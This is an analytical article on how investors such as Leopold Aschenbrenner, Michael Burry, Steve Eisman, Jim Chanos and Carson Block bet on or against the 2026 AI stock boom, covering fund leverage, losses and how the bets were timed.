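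Reports of the fund's size differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $45 billion | AsiaOne | All holdings near the peak, including those bought with loans |
| More than $20 billion | 张 | Clients' money near the peak |
| $16 billion | 张 | The listed holdings that Citadel bought |
| About $10 billion | Wallstreetcn | Everything left at the end of July, including private companies |

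If $10 billion was left after a 67% loss, clients' money came to about $30 billion at the end of June, assuming nobody added or withdrew any. Holdings of $45 billion would then mean about $15 billion was borrowed, or $1.50 of holdings for each dollar of clients' money.

Stanciuc gives a much higher ratio of about four to one. That can't have applied to the whole fund in June, because $30 billion of clients' money would then have supported $120 billion of holdings. It might describe the listed portfolio near the end, when losses had used up most of the money behind it. This would fit Hedgeweek's report that Citadel took over the part of the portfolio financed by brokers' loans.

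Calcalistech applies the 67% loss to the $16 billion listed portfolio alone, but the fund's returns for the year are consistent only with clients having lost about 67% of all their money in the fund. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that the fund's US-listed holdings had fallen to $1.58 billion by September 30.

The average client did worse than the 88.5% gain suggests. A gain of 439% would have turned the $1.5 billion of October 2025 into about $8 billion. Even if the fund did well in late 2025, much of the roughly $30 billion must have come from people who invested after prices had risen. Someone who invested at the end of June had lost 65% by the end of September and needed a 186% gain to break even.

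### Does the loss count against Aschenbrenner's forecast?

The July loss is hardly evidence about how fast AI will improve. The Nasdaq 100 set a record in early October, about ten weeks after the forced sale, so a fund with the same opinions and no loans could have waited for at least a partial recovery.

In his November letter, Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence in 2028. He expects the leading AI labs to have a combined annualized revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027; OpenAI's was about $50 billion in November 2026. The revenue forecast is precise enough to check. According to 晓静, he also thinks that more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies could turn out to have limited value.

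He has changed how he bets on his forecasts by ending the fund's borrowing and suspending short selling. He promised investors that the fund would never face existential risk, "even if we are totally wrong". He may eventually borrow again, but less than before.

The letter also predicts that Nvidia will lose value as its competitive advantage disappears. So Burry and Aschenbrenner both expect Nvidia's shares to do badly, though Burry thinks demand for AI is exaggerated and Aschenbrenner thinks AI will transform the economy within two years. A fall in the shares wouldn't show which of them understood AI better.

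### Skeptics who stayed mostly on the sidelines

Steve Eisman, who also bet against US mortgages before 2008, is about as pessimistic as Burry on AI spending but has taken much less risk. In June 2026 he compared the big cloud companies to airlines, which need a lot of capital and have little power over prices. Alphabet was then raising about $85 billion in its first sale of new shares since 2005, according to Benzinga's *'Big Short' Star Steve Eisman Turns Bearish On Hyperscalers (But Not Nvidia)* (2026). Eisman left Nvidia out of his warning, but by November 20 Nvidia's stock had fallen 47% from its October peak, more than twice as much as the Nasdaq 100.

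His first move, in July, was to reduce his exposure to AI by selling Alphabet shares he had owned for a long time, according to *The Big Short-profilen* (Stenlund, 2026).

By October 29, he had also shorted many of the shares in his own portfolio while still owning them, according to 金融界's *大空头”原型艾斯曼警告* (2026). An investor who owns 100 shares of a company and shorts another 100 gains on one position whatever the other loses. The owned shares also cover the short, so a price rise can't force the investor to close it. The result is roughly the same as selling the shares, and the investor makes no money from a fall.

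Eisman thought the AI trade was close to a turning point, but he wouldn't bet on an overall decline because AI stocks were closely tied to the rest of the market. A short on the Nasdaq 100 opened in early November, at around 28,000, would have gained about 10% by the low on November 25. By December 4, only about 4% of that was left. He therefore gave up little by staying out, although he couldn't have known that in October.

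He was more specific about Anthropic, expecting its next figures to show much slower growth. He cited an analysis in which its revenue per dollar of equipment spending had fallen from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third. Anyone who had shorted Anthropic at its offer price on that basis would have been down about 45% on December 4. By late November, Eisman thought AI was "no longer one trade" (Lange, 2026, *Steve Eisman Says "Stock Picking Is Back"*). If AI companies' shares now move more independently, investors will find it easier to bet against one of them without betting against the market.

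Jim Chanos prefers to bet against particular companies rather than a whole boom. In his interview with The Economist, he didn't name an AI stock he had shorted, but in 2022, before ChatGPT, he announced a bet against companies that rent out data centers. He argued that their most important customers, the big cloud companies, would increasingly build their own. Shares in Digital Realty, one of the largest of these landlords, fell by about 30% over the following ten months. They then nearly doubled by the end of 2024 as AI increased demand for data centers, so the short could have made or lost a lot of money depending on when he closed it. His firm stopped managing outside money in 2023 because clients were leaving.

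Chanos expects bad news about AI to arrive only after share prices have peaked. He says telecoms companies' sales and orders kept growing for several quarters after the stock market turned in 2000. Nvidia looks similar so far, since it raised its sales forecast in November while its shares were falling. If he's right, skeptics who wait for weak sales before betting will miss much of the decline.

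Carson Block saw no big bubble in the most valuable companies, but he thought many speculative ones would eventually make good shorts. In the first half of 2025, he published recommendations to short two companies, the advertising-software company AppLovin and the aircraft-engine company FTAI Aviation. Neither worked, and he decided that investors in such a cheerful market would ignore a company's risks. According to Kollmeyer's *What this famed short seller is waiting for*, Block said on a podcast that he would wait until a flood of new listings had exhausted demand for speculative shares.

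Meanwhile, Block's firm ran a strategy that bought 20 large US stocks whose prices had been rising. It gained about 70% in 2025 before fees, and its top holding for much of that time was Palantir. Block, a well-known short seller, was thus profiting from a stock that two others were betting against. Andrew Left was short Palantir at one point, and Burry owned puts on it. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, informed investors ride a boom in much the same way, but Block's strategy followed price momentum and did not depend on a judgment about whether Palantir was overpriced.

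### The hedge-fund losses of early November 2026

Nishant Kumar, a Bloomberg journalist who has covered hedge funds for 16 years, said one day in the first week of November was unlike any he had seen. Funds that trade shares, credit and broad economic trends all lost money at the same time, according to Thoelcke.

This was particularly embarrassing for multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many independent trading teams so that some will make money when others lose. The teams usually have strict loss limits, so if many of them own the same popular stocks, a sharp fall can make them all sell at once.

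Owners of AI stocks and short sellers seem to have been hurt on different days. Michael Ball, the Bloomberg strategist, said that traders were rebuilding positions on the Wednesday after the midterm elections and were caught off guard when the market opened on Thursday, November 5. That day's fall hurt owners of AI stocks and earned Nvidia's short sellers billions. The rebound that followed squeezed shorts and puts. Ball didn't say which companies' shares were involved, and neither he nor Kumar said how much each group lost.

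Anyone forced out of an Nvidia short during that rebound had an accurate forecast but missed most of the payoff. The shares traded at about $178 before the market opened on November 11 and closed at about $125 on November 20. Thoelcke argued on November 11 that the decline up to then came mainly from investors unwinding crowded positions, but the later fall also followed Huang's resignation and news of the accounting inquiry.

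The known losses of individual funds are mainly from October. Millennium, a large multi-strategy fund, lost 2.3% that month. Vara, a fund that concentrates on AI, lost 33% but was still up for the year. In the middle of the year, Millennium had owned about 12 million Nvidia shares, worth roughly $2 billion in early November. It is unclear whether Nvidia caused Millennium's October loss, because the share count leaves out any offsetting short positions and Millennium may have sold some of the shares by then.

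### Comparing the bets

| Investor | Forecast | Instrument | Whose money | Timing and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burry | Demand for AI and reported profits are exaggerated | Short positions, later mainly puts | His own since he closed his fund | Sold most of his puts in late November 2026 at a profit |
| Aschenbrenner | AI will improve very fast | Infrastructure stocks, software shorts and private companies | Clients' and lenders' | Had to sell in July 2026; up 88.5% for the year through September |
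| Eisman | Cloud companies are spending too much | Sold Alphabet and hedged other shares | His own | Reduced his risk before the November fall |
| Block | Two companies were overpriced | Short sales | His firm's and its clients' | Both failed in 2025, and he stopped trying |

These cases can't show which instrument is best, because the investors also differed in their forecasts, their funding and their luck. Burry's puts paid off partly because of a scandal at Nvidia. If the board had reinstated Huang a week earlier, Burry might have lost money with the same forecast and options. Aschenbrenner's loans hurt him in July, but they had also helped produce the 439% gain, and his clients might have earned less over the nine months without them.

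These bets are a selected sample, like the famous bets of earlier booms. Reporters follow Burry and Eisman because an earlier bet paid off, so the table leaves out someone who bought puts on Nvidia in 2023 and lost the premium. Burry's case would be much more informative if he published the price and size of every option he has bought since 2025, including any that expired worthless.
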